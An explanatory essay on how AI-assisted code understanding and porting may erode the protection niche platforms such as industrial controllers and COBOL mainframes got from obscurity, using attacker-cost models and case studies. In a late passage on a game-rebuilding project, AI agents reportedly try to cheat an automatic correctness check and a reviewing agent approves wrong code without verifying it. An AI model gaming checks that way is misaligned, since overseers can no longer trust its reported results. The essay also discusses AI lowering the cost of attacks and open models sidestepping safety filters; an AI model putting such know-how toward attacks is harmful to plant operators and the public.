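# AI, cheaper porting and the loss of protection by obscurity for niche platforms

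## What protection by obscurity means and which systems relied on it

Protection by obscurity is the safety a computer system has because few attackers know how it works. Sometimes a manufacturer creates it deliberately by keeping a design secret. More often it arises unplanned because the system is old, specialised or unpopular, and attackers have spent their time learning about other systems. Security specialists call it "security by obscurity" or "security through obscurity", usually with disapproval.

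Protection by obscurity matters most for niche platforms, meaning devices, operating systems and languages with few users or few experts. A typical example is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment such as pumps and valves. PLCs belong to operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to office information technology (IT). NIST, the US standards institute, also counts building automation, transport systems and door-access systems as OT in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Niche platforms outside industry include the mainframes on which many banks keep their accounts, operating systems with a tiny market share, and business programs written in languages that few people still learn.

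A break-in often starts from a flaw, a mistake in a system's design or code that makes unwanted behaviour possible. An exploit is a program or method that uses a flaw to make the system do what its owner did not allow. A patch is the maker's repair, and it protects only the owners who install it. Attack programs usually work only on the platform they were written for. One written for Windows does nothing on a mainframe until somebody ports it, or adapts it to the mainframe, which requires knowing that platform.

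In 2026 several security writers announced that AI has ended this protection. Their claim combines three statements that are better tested separately: scarce expertise did protect niche platforms, AI makes that expertise easy to obtain, and attackers act on the change. Any one of these could be false even if the other two are true. Attackers may have left niche platforms alone for another reason, for instance because the platforms weren't connected to anything. AI may explain an unfamiliar controller very well, but the attacker may still not have one to practise on. And criminals who become able to attack rare systems may keep attacking common ones because those are more profitable.

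The claim also affects how governments and AI developers should judge new models. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would cause serious harm if somebody misused it, such as breaking into a network. If every target in the test is a common system, the test may miss a new skill with rare ones.

### Secrecy and scarcity

A design can be obscure because it is secret, or because few people have read its public manuals.

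*Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (2023) shows that secrecy lengthened the work of analysing industrial equipment but did not prevent it. The researchers inspected 45 OT product families from ten large vendors and determined whether each used a conventional or proprietary communication protocol (the rules by which devices exchange messages). Conventional protocols have a published structure and meaning, so anyone can look up their security features. Proprietary protocols took more than capturing and reading the traffic. Some traffic was encrypted, compressed or in the vendor's own encoding, and the team checked its conclusions by experiment and with the vendors.

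COBOL, the language of much old business software, is publicly documented in a standard and decades of textbooks, but few young programmers know it.

AI should affect the two conditions differently. A language model trained on public manuals can answer questions about a system that few people ever studied, so the shortage of people who know the system no longer protects it much. A secret design is not in the training text, so the model has to help with reverse engineering, which means working out how a program or device functions without its source code or design documents. The result depends on what the attacker can obtain and examine.

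### What Kerckhoffs's principle rules out

The standard objection to obscurity dates from 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One of them was that the system must not require secrecy and that the enemy should be able to capture it without causing trouble. According to Petitcolas's encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, the modern form of the rule is that a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of its keys, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge.

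This advice is about what to rely on. It does not require anyone to publish a design or imply that hiding one has no effect. In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) grant that the intuition behind hiding is technically correct, because an attacker who faces a well-built system of unknown design must first figure out how it works. They object to relying on secrecy because it gives owners a false sense of security and because closed designs miss the outside scrutiny that would have exposed their mistakes.

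*Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton's technology-policy centre (CITP), gives two reasons why a key is a better secret than a design. First, an owner can use different keys in different places and at different times, which limits the damage when one leaks, whereas designs are hard to vary. Second, if a machine picks the key at random, one can calculate how much effort it would take to guess, while nobody can predict how hard an attacker will find it to guess a hidden design.

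When the details of an industrial protocol leak, many devices can be exposed for years. A vendor may use the same protocol across a whole product line, and operational technology systems typically stay in place for 10 to 20 years, according to *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025). Nobody could ever measure how much protection a rare protocol gave, so it is hard to say how much of that protection AI has removed.

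Gene Spafford defends obscurity in *Security Through Obscurity*, a post from CERIAS, Purdue University's security centre, though he takes some of the blame for spreading the slogan "no security through obscurity" in talks from 1990 and a 1991 book. He argues that defence aims to increase the work an attacker must do and, secondarily, the chance of noticing the attempt. Obscurity helps with both, since an intruder has to probe an unknown system and its owner may detect the probing. Spafford says that most current systems have security through obscurity "and it works", because a flaw does no harm until an attacker finds it. But he thinks owners should not make secrecy their primary protection, because once the secret is out, little or no protection is left and there is no way to repair it. Daniel Miessler argues more bluntly in his security newsletter, Unsupervised Learning, that any increase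 in what an attacker must do improves security.

The legal scholar Peter Swire examined when secrecy improves security. He observed in 2001 that a military base does not reveal its booby traps, yet software developers have to disclose a good deal about their code before others will trust it. In the later model that Princeton CITP summarises, the difference depends largely on how easily an attacker can probe a system to learn how it works. Secrecy helps little when probing is easy, and makes more sense when probing is impossible, difficult or pointless. This model is compatible with the conclusion that AI has weakened the case for secrecy, because AI may have made probing easier. On this view, obscurity is one added layer of protection, and its value depends on how much effort an attacker needs to get past it.

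### Four things that were scarce

An attacker targeting a niche platform could lack documents (manuals, protocol descriptions, source code), the skill to use them, equipment to test on, or process knowledge. Process knowledge is an understanding of the physical plant that the computers control, such as what a given valve does and which safeguards surround it.

Industrial systems relied on all four. *Cyber-attack TTP analysis for EPES systems* (Lekidis, 2023), an article on electrical power systems, attributes the difficulty of attacking industrial systems to their proprietary hardware, software and protocols and to the particular characteristics of each process. After getting into the network, an attacker must develop something that reliably affects the physical process and validate it on similar or identically configured systems, which usually takes a long time.

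Other niche platforms relied on fewer of the four. Research such as Lekidis's supports the entries for PLCs in the table below, but the entries for mainframes, minority operating systems and rare languages are inferences from how their makers sell and document them.

| Kind of system | Documents | Skill | Equipment to test on | Process knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLCs and other OT | Partly secret | Scarce | Costly, differs by vendor | Scarce, differs by site |
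| Mainframes | Largely public | Scarce | Costly, few owners | No physical plant, though each firm's business rules play a similar part |
| Minority operating systems | Often public, source code included | Scarce | Cheap where they run on ordinary hardware | Seldom needed |
| Rare languages | Largely public | Scarce | Cheap where the programming tools are free | Depends on the program |

Only skill was scarce everywhere, and it is also what a language model supplies most directly. This suggests that AI should weaken the protection of rare languages and minority operating systems sooner than that of power stations, where an attacker would still need knowledge of the site and hardware that a model can't supply, such as a turbine controller.

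### Whether operators counted on it

Electricity companies relied on obscurity, according to Lekidis, who wrote from inside the industry at Greece's Public Power Corporation. Lekidis reports that the people responsible for power systems thought isolation kept their installations secure. They also thought an intruder who got in could do no harm, because the commands that the machines exchange "cannot be interpreted". The second belief is a pure form of protection by obscurity. Lekidis cites no survey for it, so it is one insider's description of the sector.

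Lekidis considered both beliefs wrong. Power systems were often not isolated in practice, and publicly available software could already decode several of the protocols that generating plants and substations use. Documents on those protocols were no longer scarce by February 2023, and Lekidis does not mention AI in explaining why. Two years earlier, Makrakis, Kolias and colleagues had described the same trend in *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (2021). They found that ready-made tools and techniques were multiplying and helped attackers in the early or late stages of an industrial attack. Obscurity was therefore already protecting these systems less than some operators believed, before any effect AI has had since.

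Isolation could also explain why industrial control systems were rarely attacked for so long. Engineers designed industrial protocols for closed environments and left out authentication and encryption. According to *Uncovering Vulnerable Industrial Control Systems from the Internet Core* (2019), those gaps went largely unnoticed because the equipment sat in isolated, trusted networks, and this changed when operators began to manage controllers over the internet. For decades the same machines were both obscure and unreachable, so their low rate of attack cannot show which of the two kept them safe. Evidence that scarce expertise protected systems has to come from those that attackers could reach and still left alone.

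### Who says the protection is over

Antipov (2026), a Russian trade journalist, applies the claim directly to niche platforms in *ИИ окончательно разрушает «безопасность через неясность»* (roughly, "AI is finally destroying security through obscurity"). He writes that closed protocols, proprietary controllers and rare engineering knowledge long formed a natural barrier, and that AI is turning the expertise of a small group of specialists into a tool available on request. The industrial evidence is a US advisory from August 2026 about attackers who used AI-generated scripts against controllers. Most of the other examples concern mainstream products (Windows updates, an Android app and the firmware of an HP laptop). They support the claim that AI reads unfamiliar code quickly, but they are not evidence about test equipment or process knowledge.

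The industry newsletter Venture in Security (2026) makes a broader version of this argument in an issue sponsored by a security vendor. It accuses the profession of condemning obscurity in public while relying on it in private. It argues that most weaknesses go unexploited because attackers, like defenders, have too few people and hours to find them, and that AI agents push the cost of searching towards zero. *The day after the zero-days* (2026), published by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, makes the same point about flaws. It argues that human labour used to limit how fast flaws were found, but discovery now grows with spending on AI while patch installation does not. Both pieces discuss organisations in general and argue from economics, without measuring anything on a rare system.

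Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview can take a program without source code, reconstruct a plausible version of that code and search it for flaws. This would weaken the protection that comes from keeping code secret. As evidence that this protection is already failing, the magazine cites a 2025 Verizon report that found an eightfold rise in a year in the exploitation of flaws in firewalls and similar devices. But that report is older than the model. Firewalls are also closed in design, among the most common devices in business and of interest to attackers, so the rise shows secrecy failing on a popular product but doesn't show whether it still protects an unpopular one.

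Other writers answer that little of importance has changed. In *AI Has Changed Attack Speed, Not Security Fundamentals*, Goldfarb (2026) accepts that AI speeds up the discovery and exploitation of flaws, but argues that the response is still sound application security and defence in depth, which means several layers of protection so that one failure is not fatal. *Cybersecurity's Bottleneck*, a piece in the trade outlet Manufacturing.net, makes a similar argument about factories. It says the list of basic measures, which industrial standards have demanded for years, "hasn't changed" and begins with an honest inventory of equipment.

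Bruce Schneier, who has long written about security, agrees with both camps. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), he notes that the Five Eyes intelligence allies responded to the new models by repeating the standard advice of past decades more urgently. Yet the essay's main argument is that AI widens the gap between skill and ability, so that people who never learned to break into a system can have it done for them, which is the same point as the one about easily available expertise.

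The two camps disagree less than their headlines suggest. One describes the effort an attack takes and the other describes the defender's duties, and Antipov's own remedies (authentication, separated networks, minimal privileges, quick repair) are the fundamentals that Goldfarb defends. The disagreement matters when an owner cannot carry out these measures. Patching is common in offices, but plant operators do not do it routinely because it can interrupt the equipment, as *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* explains. A plant with unpatched controllers and a protocol that does not authenticate commands has few of the fundamentals in place, so any protection it got from obscurity was a substitute for the patches and passwords used elsewhere.

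## How the cost of porting decides which platforms are attacked

Obscurity deters a profit-seeking attacker by adding to the cost of an attack. To make a program work on a niche platform, somebody has to learn the platform, get equipment and test the program on it. This porting cost is the same whether the attacker then attacks ten systems or ten thousand.

Let n be the number of systems the attacker can reach, s the chance that an attempt succeeds, v the value of a success, c the cost of each attempt and F the porting cost. An attempt earns sv − c on average, so the platform is worth entering when

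n(sv − c) > F

Dividing by the margin on each attempt gives the break-even size, the number of reachable systems at which the porting just pays for itself:

n* = F / (sv − c)

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2025) uses almost the same formula: the profit per exploit times the number of systems affected, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit. The formula explains why criminals rarely attack programs with few users, even though these are usually less well protected. An exploit for an application with 10,000 users probably costs much less than one for an application with 10 million, but it does not cost a thousand times less.

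Only reachable systems count towards n. Isolation therefore protects a platform by lowering n, while obscurity protects it by raising F.

### An invented example

In an invented example, 2% of attempts succeed, each success brings in $500 and each attempt costs $2. The average attempt then brings in $10, which is $8 more than it costs. If porting costs $80,000, the attacker needs 10,000 reachable systems to break even. If AI reduces the porting cost to $4,000, the attacker needs only 500.

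That second figure assumes that AI makes every part of the work 95% cheaper, but a language model supplies skill far more easily than hardware. Suppose $60,000 of the original $80,000 paid for skill and $20,000 for equipment and testing. Cutting only the skill cost by 95% reduces it to $3,000, so F is $23,000 and the break-even size is 2,875.

| Invented case | Porting cost F | Break-even size n* |
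|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $80,000 | 10,000 |
| AI cuts the whole cost by 95% | $4,000 | 500 |
| AI cuts only the skill part by 95% | $23,000 | 2,875 |
| Skill becomes free | $20,000 | 2,500 |

Equipment and testing now make up 87% of the porting cost, so cheaper test equipment would lower it a great deal, while further progress in AI skill would have little effect.

In this example, AI changes the decision only for platforms with between 2,875 and 10,000 reachable systems. A platform with 1,000 is still unprofitable at $23,000. One with 50,000 was already worth attacking at the old cost, so if criminals left it alone, they had some other reason. Even within the range, an attacker with limited time may earn more elsewhere. Porting to a platform with 5,000 systems would bring a profit of $17,000, so a gang that can make $50,000 from Windows in the same weeks has no financial reason to do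 it.

The margin matters as much as the porting cost. If each attempt cost $9, the margin would shrink to $1. The attacker would then need 23,000 systems even at the reduced porting cost, more than twice as many as before AI. If sv is below c, every attempt loses money, and the platform isn't worth attacking however low F falls.

AI can also make mistakes, which lowers s. Carlini and colleagues argue that this matters little to a criminal, because if 10% of attempts fail because the model imagined a flaw, the attack loses only 10% of its value. In the example, that loss would cut the margin from $8 to $7 and raise the break-even size from 2,875 to about 3,290. The argument works for cheap attempts on many similar machines but is weaker for a single plant, where one failure may alert the operator.

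### When Macs became worth attacking

Apple's computers are a useful test of the model because, unlike most industrial controllers, they were connected to the internet during the years when attackers ignored them. The technology writer John Gruber (2008) observed that the Mac had about 5% of the market but almost no malicious software. If attackers had divided their efforts in proportion to market share, about 5% of malicious software should have been for the Mac.

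O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used game theory to predict when this would change. A 2012 Forbes article by Andy Greenberg, which MacSurfer reproduces, sets out the calculation. O'Donnell assumed that Macs ran no antivirus software, that all other computers ran software that caught 80% of new malware, and that every machine had the same value, v, to an attacker. If f is the share of computers that are not Macs, an attack on them yields (1 − 0.8)fv and an attack on Macs yields (1 − f)v. These yields are equal when f is 5/6, so Macs become the better target once they pass about 16.7% of the market.

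Below that share, every attacker in the model prefers Windows, which would explain why the Mac had almost no malware rather than an amount proportionate to its share. Gruber doubted that any single reason was enough, and thought a large part of the explanation was that Mac users were less tolerant of unwanted software.

Attackers arrived earlier than O'Donnell had predicted. In April 2012 the Flashback malware infected around 700,000 Macs, when Macs had about 11% of the market, as Rik Farrow recounted in ;login:'s *Musings* (2012). O'Donnell attributed this to improved antivirus software, which made Windows a worse target. In a test that March, the weakest antivirus product caught 93.1% of samples and the best caught 99.7%. Greenberg put a detection rate of 93% into the equation and got a market-share threshold of 6.5%, which Apple had passed years before.

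This correction still gets the timing wrong, since attackers were early by the first threshold and late by the second. The cost of porting could explain why they were late. O'Donnell acknowledged that the model left out the cost of switching, including the time malware authors would need to learn to program for a new operating system. But antivirus detection was also changing during those years, and nobody measured the switching cost, so we can't tell from the Mac's history how large it was.

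Better evidence comes from Tikkanen, a security specialist who watched the criminal market. Tikkanen told Scientific American, for its article *Big Mac Attack* on the same outbreak, that Windows and Mac systems took roughly equal effort to break into. But criminals could buy Windows malware for hundreds or thousands of dollars, while there was no real market for Mac malware, so attackers had to build their own. On this account, the cost of porting held down attacks on Macs, though this is one specialist's judgement.

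In 2021 Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, testified that the Mac had more malware than Apple found acceptable and that some infections had affected hundreds of thousands of people, according to Slashdot's *Craig Federighi Says the Mac Has An 'Unacceptable' Malware Problem*. Apple had a reason to make the Mac look bad, because it was defending its tighter control of the iPhone at the time. Still, the Mac had lost much of its protection before language models could have helped anyone port malware to it.

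### Why attackers keep the exploits they have

O'Donnell's attacker chooses between platforms. Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, considered when an attacker who already has a working exploit will replace it, and proposed that attackers put this off for as long as they can. In their model, an exploit's value is the number of systems it works on times the revenue from each, minus the cost of making and delivering it. That number falls as owners update their software, and the attacker builds a replacement only when the old exploit has lost enough of its value.

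They tested this on attacks that the security company Symantec recorded against more than a million machines between July 2009 and July 2012, covering 120 flaws in 48 programs. For most kinds of software, a single flaw accounted for the great majority of attacks on any given version. Until about 800 days after a first attack, a machine's next attack was more likely to use the same flaw than a different one. After 1,000 days, the old exploits still accounted for about 20% of attacks. Server software fitted this pattern less well, because attackers used several flaws in one version.

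In one exception, attackers used two flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer. The published code for the second exploit was the first exploit's code rearranged, with different variable names, so it had taken almost no work to make. This is the closest case in the data to what cheap AI labour might do, and it fits the model's prediction that attackers lose most of their reluctance to use a second exploit when the fixed cost of making it nearly disappears. But it is a single pair of flaws, in one of the most widely used programs in the world.

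*The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021), the later version of the theory, gives an equation for how long an attacker waits before bringing out a new exploit. The attacker pays a large sum up front and then collects revenue that shrinks as owners install patches. The best wait is longer if the new exploit costs more relative to the revenue from each system, and shorter if it opens up many systems that the old one could not attack. With ordinary discount rates, the wait is at least 100 to 400 days. The "all-powerful" attacker, who exploits every flaw, is the special case in which a new exploit costs nothing.

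Allodi and colleagues checked the predictions against 2.3 million observations from Symantec. The estimated effects had the expected signs once they allowed for differences between users, but the model explained only about 10% of the variation in how many machines were attacked. They also offer a rival explanation, that very few people may be able to write exploits, and those few lack the time to write more rather than the willingness. They think the competitive underground market in exploits counts against this, but they can't rule it out with their data.

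The difference matters less for niche platforms than it sounds, because AI would ease either constraint. New exploits would take less work for people who now avoid that work, and more people would be able to write them if a shortage of experts was the limit.

The theory has two consequences for rarely attacked systems, though both go beyond the data, which covers browsers, plug-ins, servers and other mainstream software. An attacker whose old Windows exploit still makes money has little reason to port anything, even if porting becomes cheaper. But an exploit for a platform that owners seldom patch earns money for longer. In the equations, the lifetime revenue of a final exploit is proportional to 1/(λ + δ), where λ is the rate at which owners patch and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. A plant that leaves its controllers unpatched for years therefore gives an attacker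 more time to recover the porting cost.

### Costs that recur with every target

Cheaper porting does not reduce c, the cost of each attempt. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research built an explanation of cybercrime around this cost. His paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) distinguishes scalable attacks, whose total cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked, from non-scalable attacks, which take effort for each person, so that doubling the number of targets doubles the cost.

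The paper's example is a real spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the spammers just broke even, the same money would have paid for an hour of minimum-wage work on each of 386 victims. In one experiment that Herley cites, a generic phishing email fooled 16% of recipients and a personalised one fooled 72%, 4.5 times as many. But the spammers reached about 900,000 times as many people. The personal approach therefore pays only against victims who are much richer than average, and only if the attacker can identify them.

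Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, adds the costs of finding worthwhile victims and of turning access into money. Suppose that one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts. The attacker must then find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among the worthwhile targets as among the rest. Access alone is worth little. Criminals were paying $100 to $180 for a thousand infected machines in developed countries. At 18 cents a machine and the 2% success rate of the invented example, an attempt would bring in about a third of a cent but cost $2. Herley concludes that most assets escape because the expected takings are below the cost of an attack, so nobody targets them.

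This gives a second economic reason why criminals might leave an industrial controller alone. It holds no bank passwords or customer records, so an attacker has to make money another way, such as demanding a ransom to end a stoppage. Process knowledge also differs from site to site, so most of the cost of acquiring it falls in c rather than F. In another invented example, if studying each plant took $400 worth of effort and 2% of attempts succeeded, a success would have to be worth more than $20,000 to justify an attempt, even if porting were free.

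AI may lower c as well, and in phishing it already has. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2025) divided 101 people into four groups and sent each group a different kind of email. Generic messages got 12% of recipients to click a link. The rate was 54% for both human experts' messages and fully automated AI messages, and 56% for AI messages with some human help. The automated messages achieved the same 4.5-fold improvement that Herley had treated as too expensive to use widely. The groups were small, and a click does not by itself earn the attacker money, but tailoring a message to one person no longer takes an hour of human work.

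AI can also raise v. Carlini and colleagues had language models search half a million emails from the bankrupt company Enron for passwords. The models found more than 600, while a conventional tool found slightly over 300. Searching with the models cost roughly $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the tool, so the extra passwords covered the added cost if each was worth more than about 40 cents. The researchers expected the price to keep falling.

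Phishing emails are a favourable case for AI because the model can read everything it needs. Much of what an attacker would need to know about a water plant is in drawings, local habits and the equipment itself. The economic research does not establish whether AI reduces c for water plants as it has for phishing.

### Attackers who do not need a profit

The argument so far concerns attackers who want money. Carlini and colleagues list curiosity, ideology, disruption, the theft of trade secrets and national security as other motives but set them aside. The Mac's early history suggests that these motives matter. A contributor to SecurityBrief UK with nearly 20 years' experience of Mac malware recalled that virus writers targeted Macs more in the years before OS X, when the machines were rarer and more expensive. The contributor's explanation is that nearly all early virus writers were hobbyists.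 A hobbyist may enjoy learning an unfamiliar system, in which case the work of porting is no deterrent.

Another exception is a state that wants to disable one particular power station, so that n = 1. It attacks if the chance of success times the value it puts on the result exceeds F + c. If it values the result at millions of dollars, a porting cost of $80,000 did not protect the station, and a fall to $23,000 changes little. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues expected the models of early 2025 to give states no significant help. Later models are much more capable and may save a state time, which is not included in the formula.

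States do have to consider retaliation, which criminals can more easily ignore. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), a model of attacks on mobile networks, subtracts from the attacker's payoff both a fixed development cost and the expected loss from being identified or punished. AI can reduce the development cost without reducing the fear of retaliation.

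Attackers' different motives also limit what we can learn from past attacks. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of attacker: a profit-maximiser, who spreads attacks over soft targets; a state preparing for disruption, which is nearly indifferent to cost; and an attacker who only wants to disrupt. Most recorded attacks are criminal, so they reveal little about what the other two would do. The argument is about finance, but it applies equally to a controller that criminals have ignored for 20 years. That history shows that attacking it was unprofitable, which would not deter a saboteur.

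### One expert's tool and many users

The formula also assumes that each attacker pays the whole porting cost, but most do not. Allodi and colleagues note that mass attackers seldom develop their own methods and usually take them from a shared pool, often by buying them. Ready-made software has also let criminals expand attacks quickly in the past, according to Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious*.

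Selling a tool spreads the porting cost without removing it. If four gangs each pay a quarter of the $80,000 and divide the victims between them, they still need 10,000 reachable systems in all. But if somebody gives the tool away or loses control of it, F falls close to zero for everyone else, and any platform with a positive margin becomes worth attacking, however few systems it has. Scarce expertise therefore protects a platform only until one expert publishes a tool for it, and AI matters most on platforms where no expert has yet done this.

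### Ability without skill

Cheaper porting may also change who attacks. In the July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier compares AI users with the "script kiddies" of earlier decades, who ran attack tools they could not have written and did not understand. The number of potential attackers rose as those tools spread, and Schneier expects AI to raise it much further. He thinks restrictions in commercial models will not prevent this for long, because people can run smaller, unrestricted open models on their own computers.

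Schneier worries about the character of attackers as well as their number. Doctors know how to poison people and bridge engineers know where to place explosives, but few of them use that knowledge to kill. He argues that the long process of learning a skill also instils a moral code. People who get the ability from a machine skip that process and belong to no profession whose norms might restrain them. The essay supports this with analogies and offers no data on hackers. A commenter suggested that long training may instead weed out impulsive people, which would raise the same worry.

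Another commenter replied that the number of unskilled attackers does not matter, because a defence that stops one stops them all. That is reasonable for a patched office network, but it does not help a plant whose controllers accept commands without checking who sent them. The same commenter conceded that if one unskilled attacker can get in, they all can.

In the invented example, the people to worry about are those with a strong motive and a modest budget. A group with a grudge against one utility and $25,000 to spend could not have paid $80,000 to port an attack, and it would have had no interest in other victims, however many there were. Now that porting costs $23,000, the group can afford it, provided it can also learn enough about the plant with the remaining $2,000.

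## How AI cuts the cost of translating and understanding unfamiliar code

Lawful software projects are the best evidence of how much AI reduces the cost of porting, because the people who run them often publish what they built, how long it took and what went wrong. Companies translate old business programs into modern languages, and hobbyists rebuild old games to run on new machines. Both jobs have four stages: reading the original code, working out what it does, writing an equivalent, and checking the new version against the old one.

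Language models have made every stage cheaper, most of all where a computer can check the result automatically. In those cases, an AI agent (a model that can run programs, use the results and try again) can work for hours without a person.

### Reading the original

With AI, someone who has the source code can follow it without knowing the language. GitHub, which sells an AI coding assistant, describes how Julia Kordick of Microsoft uses AI to modernise COBOL systems although she never learned COBOL.

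Often the source code is not available, only the machine code that a compiler made from it. Compiling removes most of the names and explanations that programmers wrote. Decompilation means working back from the machine code to source code that people can read. According to *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026), skilled people could always do this, but the labour usually made it impractical. The article gives OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test built from private programs. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 55.9% of the challenges on one attempt. The later GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% on one attempt and 99.2% within four.

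Data formats have become easier to read too. In *Your industrial control equipment was too annoying to hack*, Strahan (2026) recalls testing a hospital application about five years ago that exchanged data in a custom format. Working out what each number meant took careful trial and error, and Strahan thinks an attacker would have given up. Strahan now calls this a simple problem for AI and expects the same of industrial equipment. But the post doesn't say how long the work took, and the recent job used for comparison involved a lightly disguised mobile app, not another unknown format.

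AI companies' safety filters can also slow this work. In a write-up on reviving a 20-year-old puzzle game, Quesma warns that filters against software cracking sometimes block decompilation too, and that a friend's account may have been flagged for it.

### Working out what the program does

A model can explain every line of a program even if it has no information about why the company needs the program. Kordick worked with COBOL experts who had decades of experience with the systems and supplied that information.

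Cognition (2026), which makes coding agents, explains why experienced staff's knowledge of old business systems is hard to replace. One piece of data may be spread across thousands of programs. Staff recognise it from naming conventions and company habits they have seen for 30 years, while a model starts without that knowledge. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Learnings from COBOL modernization in the real world*, a sales text for a modernisation platform, likewise says that the hard part is understanding the existing system.

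*From Black Box to Blueprint* (2025) describes systems with missing or outdated documentation whose developers left long ago, so the owner can see a system's output but not how the system produces it. The article argues that AI can help reconstruct what such a system is for, even without source code. The owner still has an advantage over an outsider, who can't watch the system at work or ask its users about it.

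### Writing the equivalent

Writing new code now takes very little time. In *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, Suiche describes how Anthropic's model wrote a Windows-style kernel, the core of an operating system, from an empty project. The kernel started in an emulator, a program that imitates a computer, and passed 14 self-tests. Those tests were part of the same project, so they show that the kernel did what its design required, but not that ordinary Windows programs would run on it.

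In 2024 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, announced TRACTOR, a programme to automate the translation of old C code into Rust, a newer language whose rules prevent many memory errors. Both languages have plenty of public code for a model to learn from, so TRACTOR's success would not show that AI can translate code into a rare language.

The direction of translation makes a large difference with rare languages. In *COBOL-Coder*, Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a model specially on COBOL and tested it on short programs. It translated up to 83.9% correctly from COBOL to Java, but at most 34.9% from Java to COBOL, where general-purpose models scored close to zero. A company leaving the mainframe needs only the easier translation out of COBOL, but anyone who wants a modern program to work on a niche platform may need to translate into a rare language.

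The general-purpose models in that comparison, such as GPT-4o, are old, and current ones would probably do better. But models still have far more Java than COBOL to learn from, which is likely the cause of the imbalance.

Models also make small mistakes that are hard to see. According to the reverse-engineering blog Hooked on Mnemonics Worked for Me, they often find the right functions in an unfamiliar program, which looks like the difficult part, but then get the size of a number, the order of operations or the order of bytes wrong. The resulting code may look right but calculate the wrong answer.

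### Checking the new version

People normally find such mistakes by running the program, and so do coding agents, which write code, run it, look at the output and make corrections. Cognition says that an agent cannot do this with COBOL because its computer is not a mainframe and cannot run the code.

That claim is too strong for COBOL itself. Dau and colleagues compiled tens of thousands of public COBOL programs with a standard compiler and used GPT-4o to repair the errors it reported. But an ordinary computer lacks the mainframe's job scheduling, databases and connecting software, which real business programs depend on.

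A company can avoid part of this problem by recording the old program's inputs and outputs, then giving the same inputs to the new version and comparing the results. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* mentions bank batch jobs, which process many records in one run, as a suitable case. People still have to choose which records to test, because a test built from one ordinary month may miss a rule that applies only in a leap year.

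### How hobbyists rebuilt commercial games

Old video games have an even better check. Speed runners reverse-engineer them to look for glitches, archivists to recreate lost code, and hobbyists to run console games on a PC, according to *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) on the news site 404 Media.

Many of them practise matching decompilation. A volunteer takes one function, a small piece of the program with its own job, studies its machine code and writes C code that should do the same thing. The volunteer then compiles the C code with the original compiler and settings. If the result matches the original machine code byte for byte, the new function must behave the same way, and it is finished. Otherwise the volunteer changes the code and tries again.

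Decompiling a moderately sized game used to take a group of volunteers years, according to the administrator of decomp.dev, a website that supported such projects. In autumn 2026, the projects for GoldenEye 007, Super Smash Bros. Melee and Halo: Combat Evolved all reached major milestones within a few weeks.

TechSpot gives three reasons for the sudden progress. Byte comparison produces a clear pass or fail, so an agent can repeat it for hours without a person checking the work. The software for taking programs apart and comparing versions had matured. Volunteers had also already spent five or six years on many of these games, so AI was largely finishing work that was nearly done. The time AI took to finish those games is therefore not a measure of how long it would take to rebuild one from the beginning.

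In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, Maurice Heumann (2026) gives a much fuller account of one project's costs. He describes three months spent rebuilding a first-person shooter, which Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 (2009). In the first month, three agents rewrote the code and a fourth reviewed it. They got through about 80% of the game, and the rebuilt version started, displayed its menu and loaded maps. The new code was also very easy to read.

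Much of the code was wrong. The agents had confused types of data, invented some logic and left out other parts. In one place they replaced a simple memory lookup with a method that was orders of magnitude slower. The reviewing agent let many changes through because it relied on the other agents' comments justifying them instead of checking the original code. Heumann blames the lack of any definition of "correct".

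The team then added an automatic check that compared each rebuilt function with the original and returned a pass or a fail. Tom's Hardware reports that the agents at first tried to cheat it. By October, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched byte for byte. The 16% that were present but didn't match may also work properly, since different machine code can do the same job, but they have no match to prove it.

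Heumann estimated that the project used 600 to 700 billion tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies measure use. Heumann did not pay for them personally, but put the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions or $200,000 to $250,000 without them. The AI cost of a port can therefore vary more than a hundredfold depending on how the user buys access. Neither cost estimate includes the time of Heumann and the other participants, who spent much of the first month improving the set-up and writing instructions for the agents.

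Smaller projects also needed human preparation. One hobbyist spent a year studying the subject and building tools before starting on a Game Boy Advance game from 2001. *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?*, from the same series of articles, tested language models on 60 functions from two other games. *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* later reported that the AI system matched 74% of the functions in the benchmark, while the whole-game project had reached 51%. The chosen game has unusually large functions, which may explain some of the gap.

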